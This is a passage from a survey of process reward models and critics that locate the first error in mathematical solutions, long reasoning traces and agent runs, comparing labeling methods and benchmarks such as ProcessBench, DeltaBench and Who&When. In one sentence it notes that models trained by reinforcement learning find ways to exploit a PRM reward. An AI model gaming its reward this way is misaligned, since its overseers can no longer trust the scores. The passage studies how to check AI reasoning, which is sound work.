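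The researchers checked the labels against 160 steps from GSM8K solutions that they had marked by hand. With a 70-billion-parameter completer and four completions per step, the hard labels were 86% accurate. That is good for a method that needs no human labelers, but the problems are grade-school level and the completer had been trained on versions of the same questions. When the researchers removed those questions from its training data, label quality dropped markedly.

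### Binary search for the first error

Finishing a solution eight times from every step takes a lot of compute. In *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision*, Luo, Liu and colleagues (2024) reduced the compute needed with OmegaPRM, which searches for the first error by repeatedly halving the solution. If at least one completion from the middle of a wrong solution reaches the right answer, OmegaPRM treats the first half as correct and searches the second. Otherwise, it searches the first half.

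Their own example fits a solution of eight steps:

1. From the end of step 4, a quarter of the completions are right, so the error must come later.
2. From the end of step 6, half are right, so the error is in step 7 or 8.
3. From the end of step 7, none is right, so step 7 is the first error.

At eight completions per check, binary search for the first error in an eight-step solution takes 24 completions, compared with 64 for checking every step. The advantage grows with length, since doubling the number of steps adds only one check to the search.

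OmegaPRM also keeps every completion it makes. Completions from the same point share their opening steps, so they form a tree, and the method can next search any completion that ends in a wrong answer. It prioritizes wrong completions from points where most completions succeed, because these contain mistakes the model could have avoided. With the same amount of computation, Luo and colleagues got 200,000 labels by checking every step and 15 million with this method. They trained on 1.5 million of those 15 million.

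Voting alone accounts for most of the published gain. Luo and colleagues report that Gemini Pro's accuracy on MATH rose from 51% to 69.4% when they weighted a vote over 64 solutions by the scores of a PRM trained on these labels. An unweighted vote over 64 solutions reached 67.2%, so the PRM added about two points. Weighting by a PRM trained on PRM800K gave 67.6%.

Binary search can also miss the first error because it assumes that completions started before that error succeed and those started after it fail. If the error is in step 2 but one completion from step 4 happens to reach the correct answer, the search moves to the second half and never returns to the first. Checking every step might still catch the error at step 2.

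### Why Monte Carlo labels mislead

The Monte Carlo label estimates how likely the completer is to reach the right answer from a given point, not whether the step is correct. A wrong step can get a good label if a strong completer corrects the error, and a correct step can get a bad label if the rest of the problem is too hard for a weak completer.

More completions don't solve this. If a single completion from some point succeeds with probability q, the hard label after N completions is "correct" with probability 1 − (1 − q)<sup>N</sup>:

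| Chance that one completion succeeds | 4 completions | 8 completions | 16 completions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 19% | 34% | 56% |
| 10% | 34% | 57% | 81% |
| 50% | 94% | 99.6% | almost 100% |

A success rate of 10% could belong to a wrong step that the completer sometimes repairs or to a correct step in a hard problem. More completions improve the hard label for the correct step but worsen it for the wrong one. Wang, Li and colleagues saw the second effect on GSM8K, where hard labels became less accurate beyond four completions. Soft labels came closer to the human labels with more completions, but they still reflect both the difficulty of the problem and the quality of the step.

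Solutions that reach the right answer despite an error get the worst labels. The model that wrote the solution recovered from the error, and other completions from that point often will too, so most or all of the steps are labeled correct. ProcessBench has 521 such solutions, and Zhang and colleagues measured how often various PRMs located the error in them. Their percentages imply that a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model located the error in 19 of the 521 when trained on the Math-Shepherd data and in 174 when trained on PRM800K.

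Researchers disagree about whether to train on hard or soft labels. Wang, Li and colleagues found little difference. Luo and colleagues got 70.1% accuracy on individual steps with soft labels and 63.3% with hard labels, on a small test set they made. Zhang and colleagues also saw little difference at first, but after they removed the noisiest labels, training on hard labels worked much better. They argue that a step is either correct or not, and that giving a correct step a label of 0.4 because the problem is difficult blurs the distinction the PRM has to learn.

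Stricter hard labels, which required two, three or more of the eight completions to succeed, made results worse with each increase in the threshold. A higher threshold flags more of the wrong steps that a completer can recover from, but it also flags more correct steps in hard problems, and that apparently does more harm.

### Labels from a judging model

A language model can also read a solution and label each step directly. Zhang and colleagues compared these labels with Monte Carlo and human labels by training the same 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on each kind. They used Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct to label the same 860,000 solutions they had labeled by Monte Carlo. The table gives the share of errors located and the share of sound chains accepted on two parts of ProcessBench, the average location F1 over all four parts, and the accuracy of best-of-8 selection on seven other test sets.

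| Training labels | Examples | GSM8K: located / accepted | OlympiadBench: located / accepted | Average F1 | Best-of-8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo (Math-Shepherd data) | 440,000 | 46.4% / 95.9% | 7.4% / 93.8% | 28.9 | 64.3% |
| Monte Carlo (Qwen solutions) | 860,000 | 62.3% / 91.2% | 12.7% / 41.3% | 40.1 | 65.9% |
| Judging model (Qwen solutions) | 860,000 | 44.0% / 99.0% | 24.7% / 97.1% | 46.5 | 65.3% |
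| Human (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 53.1% / 95.3% | 35.7% / 87.3% | 56.5 | 64.9% |

The middle two rows are the cleanest comparison because only the labels differ. The PRM trained on Monte Carlo labels did better on grade-school problems, but on Olympiad problems it rejected more than half of the sound chains and still located few errors. One would expect this if completers had failed to reach the right answer from many correct steps in hard problems and the PRM had learned to score such steps low. The PRM trained on the judge's labels rejected few sound chains but missed more of the easy errors.

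Training on human labels gave the best score for locating the first error, with the least data, even on problems harder than any in PRM800K. The comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of the labels, because the reasoning chains also differed. People also labeled ProcessBench, and a PRM trained on human labels may share some of those annotators' conventions about what counts as an error.

In the last column, the PRM with the second-worst location score was the best at choosing answers, and the one with the best location score came third. All four chose answers less accurately than a majority vote. Choosing well depends on estimating which chains end correctly, which is roughly what a Monte Carlo label measures. Wang, Li and colleagues' claim that their labels beat PRM800K can therefore be true even if Zhang and colleagues are right that Monte Carlo labels are the worst.

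Zhang and colleagues then combined the two automatic methods through *consensus filtering*, keeping a solution only if the Monte Carlo labels and the judge's labels agreed on where the first error was. They kept about 40% of the 860,000 solutions. A PRM trained on these located errors far better than one trained on all the Monte Carlo labels, and about as well as one trained on all the judge's labels.

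Agreement helps because the two methods tend to fail for different reasons. The completer may be unable to finish a hard problem, while the judge may overlook a subtle error. The filter can't remove errors that both methods miss, such as a wrong step that reads well and still leads to the right answer. It probably also removes many difficult cases, much as ProcessBench lost the chains its annotators could not agree on.

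### How well PRMs locate errors

Zhang and colleagues applied consensus filtering to a larger collection and used it to train two PRMs, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B and its 72-billion-parameter version. The table compares them with earlier PRMs on ProcessBench. The last column gives the number of errors each PRM located in the 521 chains that had right answers but wrong steps. These numbers are calculated from the published percentages.

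| PRM | Source of labels | Average F1 | Errors located in 521 right-answer chains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B | Monte Carlo | 31.5 | 73 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained on PRM800K | Human | 56.5 | 174 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | Monte Carlo and judge in agreement | 73.5 | 290 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | Monte Carlo and judge in agreement | 78.3 | 342 |

The 7-billion-parameter PRM beat the one trained on human labels by 17 points, although both started from the same model. Human labels are individually better, but the automatic pipeline could draw on about 500,000 problems. Filtering alone had only raised the earlier PRM to the level of the judge's labels, so the larger collection probably explains much of the gain. The new PRM also outscored Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, the judge that had helped label its data, which scored 61.2 when prompted as a critic.

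Even the larger PRM scored below the prompted reasoning model o1-mini, which scored 87.9. The PRM took much less compute to run for its size, since it processes a chain once and generates no text.

Pandit and colleagues later tested Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B on Hard2Verify, where it scored only 37.3. This may be because the PRM learned from solutions by Qwen models, which are much weaker than the models that wrote the Hard2Verify solutions. Another possible reason is that most Hard2Verify problems are open-ended. Monte Carlo labeling needs a final answer to check, so a PRM whose training data all went through it has had little training on anything like a proof, where the argument is the whole result. Nobody has tested these explanations separately.

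Zhang and colleagues also found signs that some PRMs behave like outcome reward models. In four of the PRMs they examined, including Math-Shepherd's, the final step had the lowest score in more than 40% of the solutions. The final step usually just states the answer, so a low score there suggests that the PRM is scoring the answer instead of the steps. They attribute this to developers tuning these PRMs for best-of-N selection, which only checks answers.

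### PRMs that write out their checking

A standard PRM uses the same small amount of computation on every step, whether the step is trivial or central to a proof. A generative PRM writes out its checking, as a prompted critic does, before giving a verdict on each step. The probability it assigns to the word "correct" can serve as the step's score. GenPRM and ThinkPRM are two such models from 2025.

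In *Process Reward Models That Think*, Khalifa, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) made ThinkPRM from open reasoning models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. Before training, these models were unreliable critics. Changing a few words of the prompt moved their location F1 by as much as 3 to 4 points. Some tried to solve the problem instead of checking the solution, and some repeated themselves until they reached the output limit without giving a verdict.

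The researchers had QwQ-32B-Preview write checks of solutions from PRM800K. They kept a check only if it had the right format, was not too long, and matched the human label on every step. They collected 1,000 checks, using about 8,000 step labels, and trained each model to imitate them. Training the largest model took four and a half hours on a single processor.

In one published example, ThinkPRM checks a solution's claim that cutting a unit cube from one corner of a 4 by 2 by 2 block doesn't change the surface area. It recalculates the original area, 40, and then works out that the cut removes three unit faces and exposes three new ones. A reader who doubts the verdict can check this reasoning, which wouldn't be possible if the model gave only a score.

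Khalifa and colleagues compared ThinkPRM with standard PRMs that started from the same models and were trained on all of PRM800K, which had 712,000 labels in their version. ThinkPRM was trained on about 1% as many labels but located errors better on ProcessBench, by up to 8 F1 points. Although its training covered only mathematics, it also did better at choosing answers to a set of graduate-level science questions (by 8%) and at programming (by 4.5%).

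The 1% figure doesn't count the base models' earlier training. Khalifa and colleagues started with models that could already reason at length, and the 1,000 checks mostly trained them to apply that ability in an orderly way. The smallest model gained more than 70 points, so it must have scored close to zero before training. Much of that gain probably came from learning to finish the check and state a verdict in a readable form. The standard PRMs started from the same reasoning models, but they can't use that reasoning ability because they are classifiers and generate no text.

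ThinkPRM's main drawback is that it takes longer than a standard PRM, because it typically writes between 1,000 and 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) for each solution, while a standard PRM writes none. The extra time hardly matters when checking one important proof, but it adds up when ranking hundreds of solutions to every problem. Given the same number of tokens, ThinkPRM did 7.2% better than an untrained model from the same base on part of ProcessBench. Users can also use extra computation to have it double-check its work or to combine several of its checks.

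The filter that selected the training examples compared verdicts with the human labels but did not examine the reasoning behind the verdicts. Khalifa and colleagues acknowledge that it may have let through some bad checks. A check can correctly mark a step as wrong but give a reason that makes no sense, just as a solution can reach the right answer through a mistake.

### Learning from the weakest step

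Two methods from 2026 try to train PRMs without step labels. The first, by Jia and colleagues, needs only the final answer for each training solution and, unlike Monte Carlo labeling, no completions. It assumes that a chain is as strong as its weakest step, so if the answer is wrong, at least one step must be wrong, and the PRM has to identify which.

The PRM gives each beginning of a chain a probability p<sub>t</sub> that it contains an error. The method combines these into one probability for the whole chain and compares that with the outcome. Taking the largest p<sub>t</sub> would follow the idea most directly, but it failed in practice. The last p<sub>t</sub> covers the entire chain, so the PRM learned to put its whole judgment there and to give every earlier point the same meaningless value. Jia and colleagues therefore used a weighted average in which more suspicious points count for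 more:

p = Σ<sub>t</sub> w<sub>t</sub> p<sub>t</sub>, with w<sub>t</sub> proportional to e<sup>p<sub>t</sub>/α</sup>.

A small α brings the result close to the maximum, and a large α brings it close to a plain average. For error probabilities of 0.05, 0.1, 0.7 and 0.6, the maximum is 0.7 and the average is 0.36. The formula gives 0.67 with α = 0.1 and 0.44 with α = 1.

Jia and colleagues prove that with enough data and a small enough α, the PRM that minimizes the loss labels every prefix of a chain correctly, but in their main experiments they set α to 1. At that value, no point in the chain can weigh more than e (about 2.7) times as much as another, so the method was closer to averaging than to finding the weakest step. They chose 1 because it gave the best score on the MATH part of ProcessBench, so the benchmark's human labels slightly influenced the result.

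With a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the method averaged 40.2 on ProcessBench. The best competitor trained without human step labels scored 38.1. Math-Shepherd-style Monte Carlo labels gave 27.8, and OmegaPRM's gave 30.8. SCAN, which cleans up Monte Carlo labels using the confidence of the model that generated the data, reached 29.1. At least one competitor did better than the method on OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH, the two hardest parts of ProcessBench. With a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, the method averaged 37.6 and the runner-up 30.9.

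None of this matches a PRM trained on human step labels, as Jia and colleagues acknowledge. Zhang and colleagues trained the same Qwen model on PRM800K, and their PRM scored 56.5. Another experiment suggests where the gap comes from. Jia and colleagues reduced the human labels in PRM800K to one label per chain, which recorded only whether the chain contained an error. A PRM trained on these labels with α = 0.2 came close to one trained on the full step labels. The location of each error therefore added little, as long as the researchers knew for certain which chains had one. Final answers can't provide that certainty, because some answers that look sound rest on faulty steps. The result is tentative, since Jia and colleagues compared several values of α on ProcessBench and only the best one came this close.

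### Training without any labels

*Unsupervised Process Reward Models* uses neither step labels nor final answers. It relies on the fact that a language model's probabilities already give some indication of whether a step is correct. To score the guess that the first error is in step 3, the researchers insert a plus sign after each of steps 1 and 2 and a minus sign after step 3, then multiply the probabilities the model assigns to these signs. This is the same formula as in the worked example at the start of this section.

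Judging one chain at a time in this way works poorly, so the method puts many chains into one prompt, each with its guessed signs, and the earlier chains act as examples for the later ones. It then trains a PRM to propose the guesses that score best together. The joint score becomes very high if every chain gets the same label, whatever the chains contain, so the researchers had to add a correction. After training, the PRM reads each chain separately, like any other PRM.

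The paper uses Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and the solutions from PRM800K with the labels removed. The resulting PRM scored 58.3, 52.6, 42.7 and 39.8 on the four parts of ProcessBench, averaging 48.4. Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct averaged 37.2 when judging chains one at a time. The 11-point gain is notable for a method that uses no outside information, but the PRM still scored below the smaller PRM trained on human labels (56.5) and far below Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B (73.5). The paper acknowledges that the method may lag behind the best supervised PRMs at locating errors.

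It instead claims that its unsupervised PRM matches supervised ones on best-of-8 selection. Averaged over three test sets, the unsupervised PRM chose a correct solution 60.1% of the time, compared with 60.0% for a supervised PRM trained on the same solutions. But all ten PRMs in the comparison scored between 60.0% and 60.8%, including Math-Shepherd's PRM (60.4%) and Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B (60.6%), whose scores at locating errors are 42 points apart. Because best-of-8 selection barely separates those two, similar scores on it don't show that the unsupervised PRM is as good as supervised ones. The unsupervised PRM's clearest advantage over a supervised one was as a reward in reinforcement learning, where the models being trained took longer to find ways to exploit it.

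## Long reasoning traces and agent runs, where the first error is harder to define

Most of the chains discussed so far are short, finished solutions, but reasoning models write long internal traces before they answer, in which they guess, check and change approach. Agents, models that act through tools such as a search engine or a command line, leave a similar record of actions and results. In both cases the model may undo a wrong step, or try out an idea without claiming it is true. A mistake that matters may have no visible effect until many steps later.

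### Three candidates for the first error

In this invented example, an agent has to order a chair for each person at a meeting and have the chairs delivered to the reception desk.

1. It guesses that the attendance list is in the calendar entry, opens the entry and finds no list.
2. It opens the sign-up sheet, which has 48 names, and writes down 84.
3. It counts again and corrects the number to 48.
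4. It notes that the meeting is in room B, although the sheet says room A.
5. It finds chairs that come in packs of six, misreads this as packs of eight, and concludes that it needs six packs.
6. It orders six packs.
7. It receives the supplier's confirmation, which lists 36 chairs.

The first incorrect step is step 2. The first incorrect step that the agent never corrects is step 4, but the wrong room does no harm because the chairs go to reception. Step 5 is the first step where correcting the error would have changed the outcome, since an agent that read the pack size correctly would have ordered eight packs. The failure becomes visible only in step 7. A strict critic might flag step 1, but it was a reasonable guess that didn't help, not an error.

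Jia and colleagues define a chain as staying flawed once it contains an error, so the first error is step 2. In *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026), the labeling model is instructed to mark a step incorrect if later reasoning had to fix a flaw in it, so step 2 is also wrong. Yang, He and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the First Error*, count step 2 as an error too. They label a later step wrong if it builds on an error and right if it corrects the error or starts a sound new approach, so step 3 is correct and step 6 is not.

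Researchers who debug agents usually want step 5. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, call it the decisive error. Let Z(τ) be 1 if a run τ fails and 0 if it succeeds, and let τ<sup>(t)</sup> be the same run with a correct action at step t and suitable changes afterwards. Step t is decisive if

Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ<sup>(t)</sup>) = 0,

and the label goes to the earliest such step. The result depends on what counts as a suitable change. The paper has the later actions "adjusted accordingly to ensure correctness". If that makes every later step correct, then repairing step 2 also rescues the chair order, because the adjusted step 5 gets the pack size right, and the decisive error is just the first incorrect step again. If later steps change only where they depend on the repaired one, the decisive error is step 5. *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training*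 (2026), which uses the same labels, describes them as the earliest incorrect action that contributed to the failure, which fits the second reading.

Of the three definitions, only the first incorrect step can be identified while the agent is still working, because the other two depend on what happens later. A supervisor who approves each action in advance therefore has to use that one. Some corrections also come too late. If the agent had ordered 84 chairs before it recounted, correcting the number would not have cancelled the order. *AgentProcessBench* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives wrongly sent emails and deleted files as examples of mistakes that an agent can't undo.

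### Errors in long traces

*Can Large Language Models Detect Errors in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning?* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduces DeltaBench, a set of 1,236 traces from three early reasoning models (QwQ-32B-Preview, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking). The problems cover mathematics, programming, science and general reasoning. The traces average 4,418 tokens, too long to label line by line, so GPT-4 grouped the lines into about 16 sections per trace, each handling one subtask. Annotators with graduate degrees then marked whether each section contained an error, whether it was useful, and whether any reflection in it was sound.

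A critic has to list every section that contains an error, not just the first. The score is an ordinary F1 for these sections, averaged over traces, so its values aren't comparable with location F1. The ranking of critics is still informative:

| Critic | ProcessBench, location F1 | DeltaBench, section F1 |
|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 87.9 | 19.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 78.3 | 26.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 73.5 | 29.2 |
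| GPT-4o | 61.9 | 30.9 |

The order is exactly reversed for these four critics. One possible reason is that a critic that stops after finding one error does well on ProcessBench but misses the remaining errors on DeltaBench. The best critic, GPT-4-turbo, scored only 40.8. It caught 57% of the erroneous sections, but only 37% of the sections it flagged contained errors. All of the critics date from early 2025 or before, so the scores don't measure what current models can do.

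Prompted critics did worse as traces got longer, and markedly worse on traces of 4,000 to 7,000 tokens than on those of 1,000 to 3,000. The PRMs' performance varied less with length but was lower overall. This may be partly due to the threshold for flagging errors, which He, Li and colleagues set at one standard deviation below the average score. When sections were ranked by score instead, which requires no threshold, the section Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B scored lowest contained an error in 49% of traces.

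A critic also can't assume that a mistake has been fixed because the trace contains "wait" and a new attempt. The annotators judged about two-thirds of the reflections useless. *Good Learners Think Their Thinking* (He, Mu and colleagues, 2025) uses reflections only from traces that reach the right answer. A model finds the step where a mistake is acknowledged, then the earliest step that caused it, and then judges the steps in between. This takes less mathematical skill than checking each step from scratch, but it can find only errors acknowledged in the trace, and the paper describes its step-level judgments as unstable.

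PRMs trained on short solutions tend to penalize corrected mistakes. Yang and colleagues tested three PRMs on solutions with right answers, some without errors and others with a mistake that the model writing the solution later corrected. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B judged 98% of the first group and 88% of the second to be correct. Skywork-PRM-7B fell from 93% to 59%, and Math-Shepherd's PRM from 79% to 27%. Yang and colleagues count each rejection as a mistake by the PRM, which makes sense when the PRM is used to choose answers. But under the first-incorrect-step definition, a PRM is right to reject a solution in the second group if it flags the actual mistake.

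Yang and colleagues trained their own PRM on 1.7 million samples that a reasoning model had labeled by their two rules. On steps from long traces, it reached an F1 of 82.8, compared with 76.8 for Qwen's PRM. Monte Carlo labels work poorly on these traces because the completers often correct themselves. When Yang and colleagues labeled 1,000 solutions with two different completers, the completers agreed on only 79% of the steps, and agreed less as the solutions got longer.

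A PRM that reads from left to right also judges an odd step before later steps show whether it was useful. *GPRM* (Zhang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) gives the model the steps that follow the one it is judging. This reduced the share of cases in which a PRM marked the wrong step as the first error from 37.6% to 15.7%, largely because the model no longer marked detours as errors. A finished trace already contains the later steps, but when a PRM guides a search, the author model has to complete each candidate to supply them.

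### Labeling the steps of a tool-using agent

AgentProcessBench has 1,000 runs by five models on 200 tasks, with 8,509 labeled steps. The tasks include answering questions from Wikipedia, researching on the web, calling functions and handling customer-service conversations. A step gets +1 if it is correct and advances the task, −1 if it is wrong or harmful, and 0 if it is reasonable but achieves little. Step 1 of the chair order would get 0. After an error, steps that depend on it also get −1 until the agent corrects it or moves on to an unrelated subtask. The first error is the first −1, so a mistake counts even if the agent corrects it in the next step.

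Gemini 3 Flash Preview with reasoning enabled did best of 20 models. It labeled 81.6% of steps correctly but identified the first error in only 65.8% of runs. Fan and colleagues suggest that recognizing the consequences of an early mistake is easier than finding the mistake itself. Some of the gap may also arise because locating the first error requires several correct judgments in a row. A critic that is right on 81.6% of steps would get three consecutive steps right 54% of the time if its mistakes were independent.

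The 65.8% is a plain accuracy and not a location F1, because it also counts error-free runs that the critic rightly passed.

The step labels are less certain than mathematical ones. Two annotators agreed on 89.1% of steps, but they had seen labels suggested by three language models. A separate group labeled 100 runs without suggestions and matched the original labels on 84.1% of steps. The best critic's 81.6% is close to that, so there may be little room left to measure improvement on individual steps. Fan and colleagues don't report agreement on the first error.

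Critics had the most trouble with neutral steps, which they often labeled as correct. Whether a search was useful may depend on what the agent does with the results, and a critic that judges the step by itself has no access to that. In web research and Wikipedia questions, many first errors came in the first step, often because of a badly formed tool call. In customer-service conversations, they tended to come later, when the agent broke a policy or misinterpreted a new request.

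### Which agent caused the failure

When a system that divides a task among several agents fails, developers want to know which agent was responsible as well as which step. Who&When, the dataset that Zhang, Yin and colleagues built for this purpose, has 184 logs of failed runs from 127 such systems. Three experts spent 84 hours reading the logs and labeling the decisive error in each. They were unsure about 15 to 30% of their annotations and settled those by discussion. They sometimes had to visit the websites an agent had used to check whether the agent had missed the information it needed or the site didn't have it.

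With GPT-4o as the critic, the best method for identifying the agent at fault was to read the whole log at once, which was right 53.5% of the time. The best method for identifying the erroneous step was to check one step at a time, which was right 14.2% of the time. Both figures average the results on short logs of up to ten steps and longer logs of up to 130. Random guessing would get about 11.6% of the steps right, averaged the same way. On the longest logs, step accuracy was close to zero for every method. On logs from one hand-built system, OpenAI's o1 reached 13.8%, compared with 7.9% for GPT-4o.

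These scores are old, but in September 2026 *DCFA* (2026) still called Who&When the only widely adopted benchmark for the task. Who&When contains only failed runs, so it cannot measure false alarms.

Kim and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* that the low scores come from the labels, not the models. They had three experts independently mark every step that contributed to failure in 289 logs, and the experts differed in up to about 60% of cases. For example, one expert might fault an agent for writing code before searching the web, while another might accept either order. When the researchers sampled several answers from a model, the answers matched the experts' various labels well.

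The results were better when any of several answers could match any of several labels, but that test is easier, so they don't prove that models were good at the original one. Disagreement among experts probably explains part of the low scores, but it seems less likely to explain why a capable critic would score almost as low as random guessing.

### Tracing a visible failure to its origin

In the chair order, a critic might notice nothing until the confirmation in step 7. Wang, Yang and colleagues, who distinguish an error's origin from its visible effect, proposed a method for working backwards called PRO. It needs no training and uses one language model throughout:

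1. The model checks whether the problem and the earlier steps support each step, and whether that step is a valid basis for the next one.
2. If a step fails the first check, PRO stops there. If it fails only the second, the model splits the step and its successor into smaller pieces and checks again, and PRO stops if the conflict remains.
3. The model reads the whole chain and suggests possible sources of the error. PRO keeps up to five, including the step where it stopped.
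4. The model rewrites each candidate and checks whether the new version fits the steps around it.
5. The model compares the candidates and names one as the first error.

PRO rewrites a step to see what the change fixes, which resembles the test for a decisive error, but it checks only the neighboring steps and doesn't rerun the rest of the chain.

Wang and colleagues tested PRO on 450 medical reasoning traces, half unmodified and half with a planted error. The table compares PRO with GoV, a detector that reads only forward. The counts, each out of 225, and the F1 scores are calculated from the published percentages.

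| Model | Errors located, GoV / PRO | Sound traces accepted, GoV / PRO | Location F1, GoV / PRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 62 / 90 | 184 / 160 | 41.2 / 51.2 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 65 / 86 | 181 / 163 | 42.5 / 50.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 76 / 95 | 133 / 110 | 43.0 / 45.3 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 28 / 61 | 199 / 195 | 21.8 / 41.3 |

PRO improved location F1 by about ten points on average. Across the four models, it located 101 more errors but also rejected 69 more sound traces. With DeepSeek-V3.2, the additional rejections outnumbered the additional errors located. Some of those rejections may have been justified, since the test treats every unmodified trace as sound.

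In one trace about the cause of diabetes in a ten-year-old boy, the planted error is an unsupported causal claim in step 2. Steps 3 and 4 describe the immune system's role plausibly, but step 5 mentions "furosemide-producing beta cells", when beta cells produce insulin and furosemide is a drug. GoV flagged step 5 and PRO flagged step 2. The case shows the difference between the two methods, but it isn't obvious that the claim in step 2 led to the error in step 5, which is false by itself.

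An arithmetic task gives clearer evidence that PRO helps when errors can spread through more steps. PRO scored 98.4% on the shortest problems and 56.5% on the longest, compared with 99.4% and 46.6% for GoV. On ProcessBench's grade-school problems, PRO's location F1 was on average less than one point higher than GoV's, and with Qwen2.5-32B both methods located 68.1% of the errors. Looking ahead for conflicts helped only when the model also reconsidered where they came from. Without the final comparison of candidates, PRO located only 44.9% of those errors, compared with 56.3% for a version with none of its additions.

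### From mathematics to other domains

With Qwen2.5-32B, GoV located 68.1% of the errors in grade-school math solutions but only 27.6% of those in medical traces. Methods that work in mathematics may therefore work less well in other subjects, but the two sets also differ in that the mathematical errors were natural and the medical ones were planted.

DeltaBench suggests that the form of the reasoning matters at least as much as its subject, since good results on short mathematical solutions did not carry over even to long mathematical traces. GPT-4-turbo scored 37.6 on the mathematics traces and 45.5 on physics, chemistry and biology. Even Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, which was trained on mathematics, scored slightly higher on science (31.1) than on mathematics (29.6), though it dropped to 23.8 on programming.

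Some of the skill at locating errors transfers from mathematics to agent runs. The larger GPRM model, trained only on mathematics, identified the earliest error in 54.0% of failed runs on Agent Error Bench, a test with household, shopping and research tasks. GPT-4.1 identified it in 28.0% when Zhang, Jiao and colleagues prompted it directly, and in 45.0% with AgentDebug, a method designed for agents. On flawed ProcessBench chains, the same GPRM model located about 69% of the errors.

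False alarms can also rise sharply in a new domain. With DeepSeek-V3.2, GoV accepted 95% of sound grade-school solutions but only 59% of the unmodified medical traces. Testing a critic in a new domain therefore requires sound examples from that domain as well as flawed ones, because a test containing only failures, like Who&When, would not reveal the problem.

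## Choosing a critic that does not share the author's mistakes

A critic's score on a test set is an average over many author models. If the critic misses 20% of flawed chains overall but 60% of those by one author, it is a poor choice for checking that author's work. There are three reasons a critic might miss the same error as the author. They may be the same model, which may treat its own earlier text as settled. They may be different models with similar training that learned the same mistake, such as a false version of the cosine identity. Or the step may be so hard to check that almost any critic would accept it.

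The remedy depends on why the critic misses the error. If the model is only biased toward its own text, pasting the chain into a new session may be enough. If the cause is similar training, the critic should come from a different developer. If the step is hard for every model, a stronger critic or another kind of check is needed. These causes are difficult to separate in practice, partly because critics sometimes repeat a flawed argument even when another model wrote it.

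### Models that review their own work

In Hard2Verify, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 each reviewed solutions by all three. Gemini and GPT-5 each caught a smaller share of the wrong steps in Gemini's solutions than in the other two models' solutions. Pandit and colleagues connect Gemini's result with earlier findings that models struggle to correct themselves, but GPT-5's result suggests a simpler explanation, that Gemini's mistakes were hard to spot. If Gemini had a blind spot for its own mistakes, its detection rate should drop more than GPT-5's on those solutions. These rates cover every wrong step, not just the first in each solution.

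Gemini accepted 92.9% of the correct steps in its own solutions, compared with 85.1% of those in GPT-5's. This could be a bias toward its own work, or a model may more easily follow reasoning written in its own style.

Pandit and colleagues are also optimistic about self-review because, on most problems, each model judged a larger share of its own steps correctly than it had written correctly, so checking seemed easier than solving. However, this result is easy to achieve. A critic that accepts every step agrees with the human labels on exactly the steps that are correct, so its checking score equals its solving score. To do better, it needs to catch only a few errors without raising many false alarms.

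*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) compares self-review with review by another model from the same family and by a model from a different family. It reports that self-review helped little on any task and that review by a different family often helped more. Models tended to favor solutions that resembled their own reasoning. Stronger models were less effective at reviewing their own solutions but more effective at reviewing those from other families. This fits the idea that similar reasoning is part of the problem, since a bias limited to a model's own text would not extend to other models in its family.

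### The same error in two places

The cleanest test for a self-review problem holds the error fixed and changes only who appears to have made it. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) ran this test on 14 open models that were not trained to reason at length. The same error appeared either in the user's message or in the model's own reply, which the model then continued. For example, a model objected when a user told it that 1 + 1 = 3, but when its own reply began with that claim, it ended the reply without correcting it.

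Let A<sub>own</sub> be the share of cases in which the model reaches the right final answer when the error is in its own reply, and A<sub>user</sub> the share when it is in the user's message. Tsui defines the blind spot as

1 − A<sub>own</sub> / A<sub>user</sub>.

The gap averaged 64.5%, so the models recovered from errors in their own replies only about a third as often as from the same errors when a user seemed to have made them. It appeared at every level of difficulty, from trivial questions to competition problems. The models evidently knew enough to correct many of the errors they left in their own replies, because they corrected them when they seemed to be the user's.

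Training on error correction reduces the blind spot. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had a blind spot of 97.1% on grade-school problems, while a model built on the same base and trained on long reasoning traces had one of 13.4%. The second model reached the right answer 69.2% of the time when the error was in the user's message and 59.9% when it was in its own reply. Tsui counted words such as "Wait" and "However" in training data and found none in the typical example of ordinary instruction data, but between 30 and 170 in typical examples written by reasoning models. Adding the word "Wait" after the error cut the average blind spot by 89.3% without any training.

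These errors were planted, and most of them were not the model's own. Tsui also collected mistakes that models had made naturally and left uncorrected, and showed them to the same models as if they came from a user. The models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them, which Tsui treats as a lower bound on the errors that the models had the knowledge to catch. Moving a chain into a new session takes almost no effort and is worth doing, but it won't help much if the model still judges the false step to be correct.

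### Whether different models make the same mistakes

Using a different model as the critic helps only if it makes different mistakes from the author. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions on Helm, a leaderboard run by Stanford. When two models both answered wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with a third if they had picked at random from the three wrong options. On a Hugging Face leaderboard with 349 models, where most questions have ten options, the rate was 42%, compared with 12.7% by chance.

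Models from the same developer agreed on wrong answers more often, but accuracy sometimes mattered more. Kim and colleagues estimate that on Helm, sharing a developer raised this agreement by 2.2 percentage points, while two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed 13.5 points more often than two average models. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, the same difference in accuracy added 5.0 points, less than a shared developer (6.6) or a shared architecture (7.6).

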